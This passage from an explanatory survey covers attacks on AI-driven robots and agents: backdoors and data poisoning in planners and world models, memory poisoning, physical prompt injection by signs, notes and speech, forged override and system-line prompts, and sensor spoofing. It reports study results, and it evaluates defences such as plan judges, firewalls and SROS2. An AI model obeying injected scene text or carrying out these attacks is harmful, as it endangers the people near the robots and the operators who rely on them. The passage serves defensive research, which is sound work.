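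The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly unsafe code, or for much larger models. It also does not show how easily an outsider could get those documents past a developer's data filters.

### World models that generate robot demonstrations

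Robots often learn from recordings of people controlling them remotely. These recordings are expensive to make, so some developers now supplement them with a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop and can generate new demonstrations or serve as a practice environment. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) examines how a dishonest supplier of recordings could exploit the use of a world model.

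The supplier delivers videos of safe, competent work with changes to the pixels that are too small to see. A developer who inspects the videos finds nothing dangerous, and a robot trained on them directly learns nothing dangerous. The changes take effect when the developer feeds the videos to the world model. For models that take text prompts, the supplier adjusts the pixels until the model's internal response to a safe prompt resembles its response to a dangerous one. A request for a video of a robot packing a toy train can then produce one of a robot packing a bomb. The supplier needs full access to the world model, which is plausible because developers are likely to use publicly available ones.

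Rathbun and colleagues tried this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5 with nine dangerous objects, generating 20 attacked videos per object in each setting and judging them by eye. Averaged over the nine objects, their success rates were:

| Camera position | Vague prompt | Specific prompt | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Slightly different | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |

Results for individual objects varied widely. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague prompt, the rate was 100% for a gun and 5% for a bottle of oil. Specific prompts are an easy partial defence, but the supplier can choose a camera position that suits the attack.

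Rathbun and colleagues did not train a vision-language-action model on these videos, so for now only the first half of the attack has been demonstrated. Objects in the videos sometimes appeared from nowhere, and the software that infers robot movements from video performed poorly on the new scenes.

The researchers did carry the attack through from corrupted data to a policy's actions in a much simpler setting, a small simulated task that the policy learned by trial and error inside a world model. They corrupted 5% of the starting images so that the world model's predictions broke down unless the policy chose the attacker's preferred action. Over five training runs, the policies learned to favour that action whenever a trigger was in view. Without the trigger, they did the task as well as unpoisoned policies.

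### Trigger words in robot task planners

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University implanted backdoors in the planner itself. They consider robots that share one language model on a central server. Each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of trained vectors that the system places before the task description to adapt the general model to a type of work, such as kitchen work. The attacker trains this soft prompt or supplies the training data for it, and never touches the server's model or the robot's hardware.

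Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L(F(P ⊕ x), y) + L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y′)

F is the server's model, P the soft prompt, x the task and τ a trigger word, and ⊕ denotes concatenation. The first term keeps the plan close to the correct plan y when the trigger is absent, and the second pushes it towards the malicious plan y′ when the trigger is present.

The attack works with several triggers, so the attacker can switch between them. With ten triggers chosen by hand, a compromised GPT2-Large also produced malicious plans after unrelated words in up to 71.6% of tests, which an owner would soon notice. Al Nahian and colleagues cut this accidental activation to 2.5% by optimising a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary and drawing nonsense words from it to use as triggers.

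On seven open models with two triggers each, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Harmful steps almost never appeared without a trigger. In a household simulator, the average success rate on ordinary tasks did not fall for any of the five models tested, although the rates for individual tasks rose or fell a lot. In another test, a compromised planner controlled a real robot arm. The robot was asked to serve an apple, with a trigger word added to the request, and it carried out a plan that ended in cutting a toy hand with a toy knife.

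The attacker needs access to the soft prompt's training and later to the text of a task. The tests covered household tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about larger proprietary planners.

The same group's defence uses a second language model to check each action in a plan before the robot carries it out. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. The danger is easy to miss when enough ordinary steps separate the pouring from the serving. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The second model then judges one action at a time, along with the actions before it, and a further model call updates the description after each safe step.

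The test used 750 household plans, with harmful behaviours inserted from a set of 91. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judging model | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% |
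| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA was worse than showing the judge the whole plan. Judging step by step led them to flag harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA did help weaker judges. Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of harmful plans when it read them whole, and PROTEA raised its recall substantially, even on the hardest cases. A developer with a capable judge would do better to show it the whole plan, which also needs only one model call per plan, while PROTEA needs about two per step.

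False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless, because they would make up a larger share of all alarms. Altaweel and colleagues also tested plans with inserted harm, not plans from a planner that MuTRAP had compromised. MuTRAP's published example is so blatant that a judge would probably catch it, but an attacker who knew about the judge could train for a subtler plan.

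### Protecting what is stored

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing defences against MemGhost, none of which controls the memory store. DataSentinel, an input filter, missed 91.6% of the hostile emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits everything the agent did, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK. Controls on the store would give defenders another chance to stop an attack, because the false entry stays there for a while before it does harm.

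One such control is to save each memory entry with a label giving its source. The agent could then use an entry from an email in a summary, but not to change a payee. Software outside the model has to attach the label, because a model that has accepted a false memory may record it as the user's own preference. The label also has to stay attached when the agent condenses its notes. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes the related idea of dividing the memory of OpenClaw-style agents into zones.

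Locking the files that load in every session would not be enough to stop MemGhost, even though its training favoured them. When Zhang and colleagues disabled those files and gave OpenClaw a searchable memory database instead, the attack still succeeded in 85.7% of scheduled inbox checks. Checking where data came from would also have done little against the poisoned robot videos, because they come from a supplier the developer trusts.

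Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do damage, but they also remove useful ones. They would not stop an attack that takes effect the next day. The July benchmark tests whether a memory carries over into a new session, not how long it stays harmful, so it cannot show how much expiry would help.

The evidence on review is better. Zhang and colleagues simulated a careful user who asks the agent to report what it checked and what it did. The attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% against Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the benefit depends on the user reading the report and deleting the entry, and nobody is there to read it during a scheduled check. Reviewing documents before they enter a retrieval database looks less promising. Human raters in *SilentRetrieval* flagged 14.7% of the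 planted documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of the genuine ones. *MemSentry* (2026) aims to automate detection for agent memory.

Rollback restores an earlier copy of the store. Deng and colleagues describe recovering OpenClaw from a checkpoint after an attacker had added a false rule to its memory, but they present this as a case study and give no success rates. The operator first has to notice the problem and work out when it began, and then loses every legitimate entry made since. With provenance records, the operator could remove only the entries that came from one sender. For a poisoned model, rollback means returning to an older version or retraining. MuTRAP is easier to undo because the server's model stays clean, so replacing the soft prompt with a clean one removes the backdoor.

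## Can a sign, a voice or a description of the surroundings redirect a robot?

The attacks described so far arrive through web pages, messages, tools and stored records. A robot also takes in words from its surroundings. Text on a wall or a sheet of paper can reach its planner through the camera, and speech through the microphone.

### How text in a scene reaches the planner

Some robots use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert pictures of letters into text. Dorzhiev (2026) built a simulated robot of this kind for *RIPA*. An OCR program reads the camera frames and publishes any words it finds to a ROS 2 topic. The controller passes those words to a language model as the user's message. The model answers with an action such as "move to zone A", which ordinary code converts into a speed for the wheels. A label on a box therefore occupies the same place in the prompt as an order from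 the operator.

Other robots use a vision-language model that takes in the image directly. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here f_v turns the camera image I into vectors, f_t does the same for the written prompt p, and the language model f_l combines them to produce the output y. This design produces no separate transcript of the sign, so a text filter cannot inspect the sign's wording.

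An attack by sign usually works because the robot reads the words correctly. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o read a sign telling a robot vehicle to go ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It still told the vehicle to proceed, reasoning that the sign suggested this was safe. Liu and colleagues locate the flaw in the step where text goes "from descriptive evidence to control authority", meaning that the system treats text in its surroundings as an instruction rather than as information. Better text recognition may even make a model easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues' signs worked better on new images with GPT-4o than with a weaker model, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

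A model can read a sign without acting on it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models and found that most could detect over 80% of the text laid over an image, but several ignored it when planning. GPT-5 recognised the words well but often left them out of its plans, whether they were hostile or useful.

### Searching for an effective sign

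Holding up a sign with an obvious command often fails. In a driving test, Burbano and colleagues found that a one-word sign had no effect in one colour scheme and worked in another. They therefore treated sign design as a search for the wording and colours, together called π, that succeed on as many images as possible:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ* ]

The function g draws the sign into image Iᵢ, and yᵢ* is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model f gives that output and 0 otherwise. Scoring each sign on many images favours signs that work from viewpoints the attacker cannot predict.

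The search has two stages. In the first, the attacker's language model proposes a short phrase, a program pastes it into the images, and the attacker's model uses the target model's answers to propose the next phrase. This produces about ten candidate phrases. The second stage samples combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the highest-scoring ones and samples more heavily around them. The attacker must be able to query the target model and must know the robot's task prompt, but doesn't need the target model's weights.

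Burbano and colleagues tested three systems. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the dangerous roof. A driving agent called DriveLM chose a car's next manoeuvre from six camera views. A drone tracking system called CloudTrack looked for a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's option on images not used in the search.

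| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

Success rates reached 92.5% on the images used in the search. The paper's conclusion rounds this to 93%, but its introduction gives 95.5%, which is higher than any figure in its results. The columns without a sign show that InternVL often made the attacker's choice anyway, so in the driving task the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

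Wording mattered more than colour, but signs worked best when both were optimised. For the drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with good wording in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of cases, those with poor wording in optimised colours in 6.3%, and those from the full search in 72.8%.

The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robot vehicle that was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the blocking vehicle, 92.5% when it was to one side and 4.3% when there was no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These figures count decisions on photographs taken under varied lighting, not collisions. In a flight simulation that tested the full control loop, a sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof.

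An attacker may not need to know the robot's task prompt. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, chose their text in advance, without seeing the user's request, and placed it where a model was likely to attend to it. Across ten models, they report success rates of 70 to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. In a small preliminary test, models were more likely to follow a sign that addressed them by their assigned name.

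### Written notes beside a robot arm

A robot arm in a workshop usually has a more specific command than "find a safe roof". In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied whether a printed note could override such a command. They photographed a real workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. Each vision-language model received a photograph and a command to place a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan, which the arm did not carry out.

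They combined three models, three table layouts, three versions of the command and 21 notes, one of them a harmless greeting. With ten trials per combination, this made 5,670 trials. The greeting never changed the plan in the attacker's favour. The other notes had these success rates, averaged over the three commands:

| What the note does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
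| Poses as an order from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicts the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| Changes the sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 20 attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Ordinary-looking labels failed completely with the robot arm, although a sign that only described a roof as safe had diverted the simulated drone. This is probably because the drone had to choose a roof and the sign helped it choose, whereas the arm's command already determined the right basket. A more detailed command did not always protect the arm. Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the command stated a rule, and then they succeeded against Gemini in 38% of trials.

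Samarakoon and colleagues also searched each model's explanation for references to the note. Of the successful attacks, 99.9% mentioned it. This allowed them to split the success rate into two factors:

success rate ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given a mention)

GPT-4o mentioned 35.1% of the notes and obeyed 76.7% of those it mentioned, so it both mentioned and obeyed about 27% of all notes. The same calculation gives about 29% for Gemini (52.1% × 56.4%) and 5% for Qwen (24.2% × 20.7%). Qwen's result is lower because it mentioned fewer notes and obeyed a much smaller share of those it mentioned. A mention shows that the model had read the note, but doesn't prove that it took the note into account before choosing a basket, because the required answer format put the explanation after the choice.

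The researchers then tried three mitigations on the same notes:

| Mitigation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the same model to check the plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all detected text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the mitigations reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task requires no reading. Covering all text would be a serious problem for a robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf numbers. The tests also used fixed notes, so the results don't show how well the first two mitigations would perform against an adaptive attack.

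### Five models in a simulated ROS 2 robot

Dorzhiev's RIPA experiments traced hostile text further, from the message topic to the wheel command. They used a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot's task was to move to zone A, and an attack succeeded if it moved towards zone B. Dorzhiev ran an ordinary command and three attacks 100 times each on five models. One attack told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, another added a line imitating a system message, and the third imitated the markers that separate roles in a prompt.

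| Model | Plain override | Forged system line | Forged role markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five models carried out the ordinary command every time. The smallest model, Gemma, was as vulnerable as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted the plain override completely. Dorzhiev suggests that these two learned in training to resist familiar override phrases but not forged structure, but did not test this. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily safer, though the experiment can't isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in family and training.

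DeepSeek's result for forged role markers shows why a few runs can mislead. The attack succeeded in all five runs of a small test, but in only 61% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 51 to 71%). If the true rate is 61%, five runs will all succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵). Five successes out of five are statistically compatible with any true rate from about 48% to 100%.

Part of the gap arises because Dorzhiev counted slow replies as failed attacks. The model's server took more than eight seconds to reply in 15 of the 100 runs. Among the 85 runs that finished, the attack succeeded in 72%. More runs also don't make up for a narrow choice of attacks, because a hundred runs of one sentence only measure how consistently a model handles that sentence.

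None of the five models was a frontier model, and the tests didn't involve a physical robot. To test the camera channel, Dorzhiev used five computer-generated images of text, one of them blurred. OCR preserved the hostile content in all five images, but a crumpled label seen at an angle would be a harder test.

### Spoken commands and false alarms

To test the audio channel, Dorzhiev converted the same three attacks to synthetic speech and transcribed each recording once with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The robot's controller, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then received each transcript 30 times. The plain override and the forged system line succeeded in all 30 runs, and the forged role markers in 29, with one timeout. Whisper had garbled the role markers, with a word error rate of 91.7%, but the model still picked out the order to go to zone B, which shows that an attack that depends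 on meaning can still work after transcription destroys its punctuation.

The recordings were clean, and nobody played them in a room. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes a method that hides a command beneath ordinary sound, because plain synthetic speech is easy for listeners to notice and works poorly in complex acoustic surroundings.

An attacker who only wants to stop a robot can use much simpler speech. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the audio transcript of a simulated home robot. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. With the most effective phrases, one warning stopped the robot in 38.3 to 74.2% of trials, depending on the model, and three different warnings stopped it in 79.2 to 98.3%. Repeating the same warning three times was less effective. They suggest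 that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, which would be sensible if the warnings came from different sources.

Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average rate of complete stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard alerts. Qwen rarely stopped, but in 88% of the attack trials it acknowledged the warning when it should have been working.

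Both studies used simulated robots. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at Black Hat USA 2026 in which talking to a Unitree Go2 robot dog led it to attack a person. The demonstration shows that speech can make a real robot move dangerously, but not how often this happens.

### False descriptions of the surroundings

Dorzhiev also tested context poisoning through data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A program in the robot divides 360 distance readings into eight directions, writes a short description of which directions are clear, and adds that description to the language model's system prompt. The attacker publishes false readings on the ROS 2 topic that this program subscribes to.

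A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left. False obstacles on all sides made it stop, and so did false obstacles in every direction except straight ahead. Each of the three versions succeeded in all 30 of its runs. These runs used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and did not test whether the false readings would still work alongside a live sensor feed.

The perfect score is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because stopping is reasonable for a robot that appears to be boxed in. Dorzhiev takes it as a sign that the controller never compared the description with other sensors or earlier readings. An attacker with this access could also send commands directly to the wheels if the robot's messages lack authentication. False readings are harder to notice than such commands, because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles.

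A printed word can also corrupt a robot's map. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the object that a simulated household robot was looking for. The robot used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space, so a picture of the word "cup" can get a similar score to a picture of a cup. Unlike in the sign attacks, the robot misperceives the scene.

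The robot accepted an object as its target when the CLIP score exceeded 0.28. Genuine targets and stickers both scored 0.28 to 0.30, while other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, so a stricter threshold would have rejected genuine targets along with the stickers. After accepting a sticker, the robot stored the false label in a three-dimensional map and did not check it again. In several runs it explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then returned to pick up the sticker.

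The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes, or 67.8%. In 37 of these the robot picked up the sticker, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of a sticker. Without an attack, the robot could at least carry the right object to its destination in only those 59 of the 1,199 episodes. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot to represent other designs that use it. The original robot's object detector was not vulnerable to the stickers.

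### A firewall between the sensors and the planner

Dorzhiev also built a firewall for the text that arrives through the camera and microphone. It first checks each message against a set of rules. It immediately blocks any message that names both zones, and sends others with suspicious words or forged structure to a second language model to judge. Messages that trigger no rule go straight to the planner.

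The firewall stopped every attack whose pattern it already knew. Dorzhiev then tested 19 reworded attacks 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%) got through and redirected the robot. All 58 successes came from two rewordings, one of which worked in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 28 of 30, so an attacker who found either would succeed almost every time.

The rules classed all the successful rewordings as clean, so the second model never received them. In a test for false alarms, the firewall also let through all 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone, so the test couldn't measure how often the two-zone rule would block a legitimate message, such as an instruction to carry a box from zone A to zone B. The false LiDAR description bypassed the firewall because it entered through the system prompt.

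### Signs that a robot should obey

Some signs keep robots and people safe, so a robot should not simply ignore them all. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses warning signs to work out where not to go. It could do so even after the researchers edited out the specific instructions and left only a general warning, because it connected the warning with barriers and other hazards in view.

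Chang and colleagues call the resulting problem "trust boundary confusion". A sign telling a car to turn right may direct it around a roadblock, advertise a car park or send it off a cliff. The wording is the same in each case, so a filter that checks only the words cannot tell the signs apart.

The tests paired images and user instructions with both helpful and misleading text. They covered agents that edit images and agents that plan household tasks for a robot. An agent counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to the text than to the user's instruction. Most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text, except GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in image editing.

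With a GPT-4o image-editing agent, simple overlaid text succeeded in 7.8% of misleading cases and 55.9% of helpful ones. A filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both figures to zero. Chang and colleagues instead used three model calls: an observer that lists all the text and symbols in the image, a judge that classifies them as helpful or misleading, and a planner that acts on the classification. This reduced the success rate to 1.1% in misleading cases and raised it to 99% in helpful ones.

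They also tried the method on a real robot arm, in two cases that called for opposite responses:

- **Wet paint.** A user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was not dry. The unprotected GPT-4o agent ignored the warning and moved the toy. With the observer and judge, the agent alerted the user.
- **Artwork.** A nearby artwork contained words telling the reader to stop and look around. The unprotected agent raised a false safety alert and refused the user's request. With the observer and judge, it treated the words as irrelevant and completed the task.

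These two cases illustrate the method but don't give a success rate on physical robots. The judge is also a model that reads the attacker's text. If it wrongly labels an attacker's sign helpful, the planner follows the sign and no longer receives the user's instruction. The defence was much weaker against images with pixel changes optimised to mislead the model. These attacks still succeeded in 33.6 to 56.2% of trials.

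A standard set of signs for robots might reduce accidental misunderstandings. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) proposes one with eight categories, each with its own shape and colour. Such a standard would not establish who put a sign up, since anyone could print a copy. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication suits closed settings such as a household, where the people who may give the robot orders are known in advance. On a public street, a robot may need to respond to a road worker it has never encountered.

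Liu and colleagues suggest deciding what each kind of text may change, including which skills it may activate and whether it can alter safety rules. A designer could let an unknown sign restrict the robot's actions but never give it a new task. A poster could then no longer make the robot take a pallet to the back door, but a false warning could still halt it. A restriction can also redirect a robot. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, a note that only forbade the correct basket led the models to choose another one in 67% of trials on average. A robot that stopped and asked its operator would avoid that mistake, but anyone could then interrupt its work by writing a note.

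## How do false sensor readings and forged messages get in, and what keeps them out?

Even a robot that ignored every sign and every stranger's voice would still depend on its sensor readings. An attacker can falsify these by interfering with the physical signal a sensor picks up or by sending the robot's software a message that appears to come from a sensor.

### LiDAR points that appear or vanish

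A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after time t, the object is at distance

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away takes about 267 nanoseconds. A basic LiDAR cannot tell its own echo from other light of the same wavelength, so an attacker with an infrared laser can change what it measures. To add a false object, the attacker fires pulses timed to match the sensor's scan. To remove a real one, the attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses that mask the true echoes.

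Many newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on knowing the scan pattern but does not stop an attacker from flooding the sensor with pulses. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor sends pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the right interval between them. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that a fast enough flood matches the interval by chance. On three commercial LiDARs, their attack removed over 96% of the points within a window 20° wide and 16° high.

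They also built a roadside device that tracks a moving LiDAR with an infrared camera and a motorised mount. It hid objects from a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away, with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed. In a separate test, a vehicle running the Autoware driving software failed to detect a mock parked car and crashed into it.

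False points can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots track their movement by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacked this process with a false wall that moved towards and away from the sensor. In simulated attacks on recorded driving data, the position error reached 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. With a real laser and an older LiDAR model, the rate was close to 100%, but the 100 runs reprocessed the same recordings with different random seeds. Nagata and colleagues expect LiDARs with randomised timing to resist the attack better.

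One response is to make the fingerprint harder to match. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a chip that randomises both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and ratio that the LiDAR sent, the marked values are those it received, and τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and surface colour weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. Under a flooding attack, the sensor measured 73% of points correctly with this check and none without it.

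Nonaka and colleagues applied the check afterwards to recordings from two scans at different laser strengths, so they have yet to show it working live on the chip. The check would also not stop an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses. Sato and colleagues point out that adding more pulses to the fingerprint raises the laser's output, which is limited for eye safety.

### False satellite positions

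A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. An attacker can therefore transmit correctly formatted copies at higher power, and the receiver will lock onto them. If the copies start aligned with the genuine signals and gradually grow stronger, the receiver never loses its lock and there is no obvious sign that anything has changed.

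Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, used an inexpensive software-defined radio to test GNSS spoofing over the air against commercial units that vehicles and roadside stations use to exchange positions. They transmitted false routes at steady speeds of 90, 145 and 200 km/h, and report that the attack degraded the service without triggering detection. They used a model to estimate an effective range of roughly 91 to 547 metres. This estimate looks cautious, since about half of the model's runs still maintained the link at 4.8 kilometres.

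Galileo, the European satellite system, offers a service that authenticates its navigation messages, but Jiménez and colleagues describe the service's use in vehicle communications as at a very early stage. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) adds that the vast majority of receivers do not support authentication, and that an attacker can record genuine signals and replay them. A replayed message still has a valid signature, but its delay gives the receiver the wrong position.

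### Sound that moves a camera

The small gyroscopes in drones and phones measure rotation with a tiny mass that vibrates on springs. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency makes it swing as though the device were turning. The sensor samples this motion far too slowly to follow it, so the digital signal shows a slower motion at frequency

f_d = f − n × f_s

where f is the frequency of the sound, f_s the sampling rate and n the whole number that makes the result smallest. With a sampling rate of 1,000 readings a second, for example, a tone at 20,001 Hz looks like a rotation back and forth once a second. The robot's software then corrects for a movement that never happened.

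*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) applies this effect to the gimbal that steadies a drone's camera. The false readings make the gimbal swing the camera, and the software that follows a person through the video can then switch to someone else nearby. The attacker needs an identical gimbal to practise on, live tracking of the drone and both people, and a way to deliver the sound.

In 110 physical trials, the attack disrupted tracking in 95.5% and switched it to the wrong person in 79.1%. Only ten of these trials were in flight, against a commercial drone's own tracking software. The attack disrupted tracking in eight of them and switched the target in six. In these flights, the sound came from a device the researchers had attached to the drone.

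Li and colleagues conclude from their bench tests that an attacker does not need physical access. But the loudspeaker was about 10 centimetres from the gimbal, so the tests give little evidence about attacks from the ground. Earlier acoustic attacks on other devices worked from up to 7.6 metres away. Tracking software with extra protection against camera shake or similar-looking objects was no more resistant in simulation. Doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 images a second helped, because the view shifts less between frames. Acoustic shielding would address the cause but usually requires redesigning the gimbal.

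### Patches that mislead a VLA

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model misinterpret the scene. It need not contain words, so a defense that covers all text in the camera image would not remove it.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes the search for one patch, δ, that works across many situations. In simplified form, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: average over x and T of J(paste(x, δ, T))

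Here x is a camera image, T is the place and angle at which the patch appears, and J measures either how far the robot's action is from the correct one or how much worse the robot does the task. Averaging over many images and placements helps the patch keep working as the robot and camera move.

Researchers have steadily reduced the access such attacks require. Earlier attacks assumed the attacker could see the robot's whole movement in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed patch designed from only a short opening segment of the movement. The patch significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes patches designed without prior knowledge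 of the model's architecture or the robot arm. These patches weaken the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction.

In tests with five robot policies and four sets of tasks, the patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also worked on models the attacker had not used to design it. A developer therefore cannot rely on secret weights to protect a model from such a patch.

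Most of these patches make the robot fail at its task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a natural-looking patch designed to steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. To make one, the attacker needs either access to the model's gradients or the ability to submit images and instructions and see the resulting actions. A company that offers its VLA as an online service gives every customer the second kind of access.

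### Forged messages inside the robot

An attacker who reaches the robot's software does not need a laser or a radio to send false sensor readings. In ROS 2, a LiDAR driver might publish distances on a topic that the navigation program subscribes to. The driver's code does not need to specify which programs receive them. The underlying middleware, usually an implementation of the DDS standard, lets programs find each other on the network and connects those that use the same topic and message type.

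By default, ROS 2 does not check who is publishing. Any program that can reach the robot's network can announce itself as a publisher of distances or wheel commands, and subscribers will accept its messages. Dorzhiev's false LiDAR readings entered through a ROS 2 topic without this check and made a simulated robot turn or stop.

This openness comes partly from the original ROS. Its central program required no authentication, and messages travelled as plain text, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). ROS 2 supports security through DDS, but developers have to switch it on with a set of tools called SROS2. They must then create and distribute keys for the robot's programs and write rules for what each program may do. Security also adds processing time to each message, which matters for walking robots whose control topics carry 100 to 1,000 messages a second.

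When SROS2 is enabled and set to refuse unauthenticated programs, each program proves its identity with a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the operator controls. A signed permissions file lists the topics each program may publish or subscribe to. If that file lets the LiDAR driver publish only distances, an attacker who takes over the driver still can't use it to publish wheel commands. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit.

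SROS2 stores each set of keys and permissions in an enclave, and every program that runs under an enclave has the same rights. An operator who runs all of a robot's programs under one enclave keeps outsiders out, but a compromised camera program can still drive the wheels.

*Securing Swarms* (2025) cautions that SROS2 alone does not guarantee security. The survey of quadruped robots describes three design flaws in SROS2 that let a participant keep access it should no longer have. Deng and co-workers presented these flaws at the ACM CCS security conference in 2022.

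### A valid signature on a false reading

Authentication shows which program sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the contents are true. If an attacker's light causes a LiDAR to measure false distances, its driver will sign them with a genuine key, and every subscriber will accept them.

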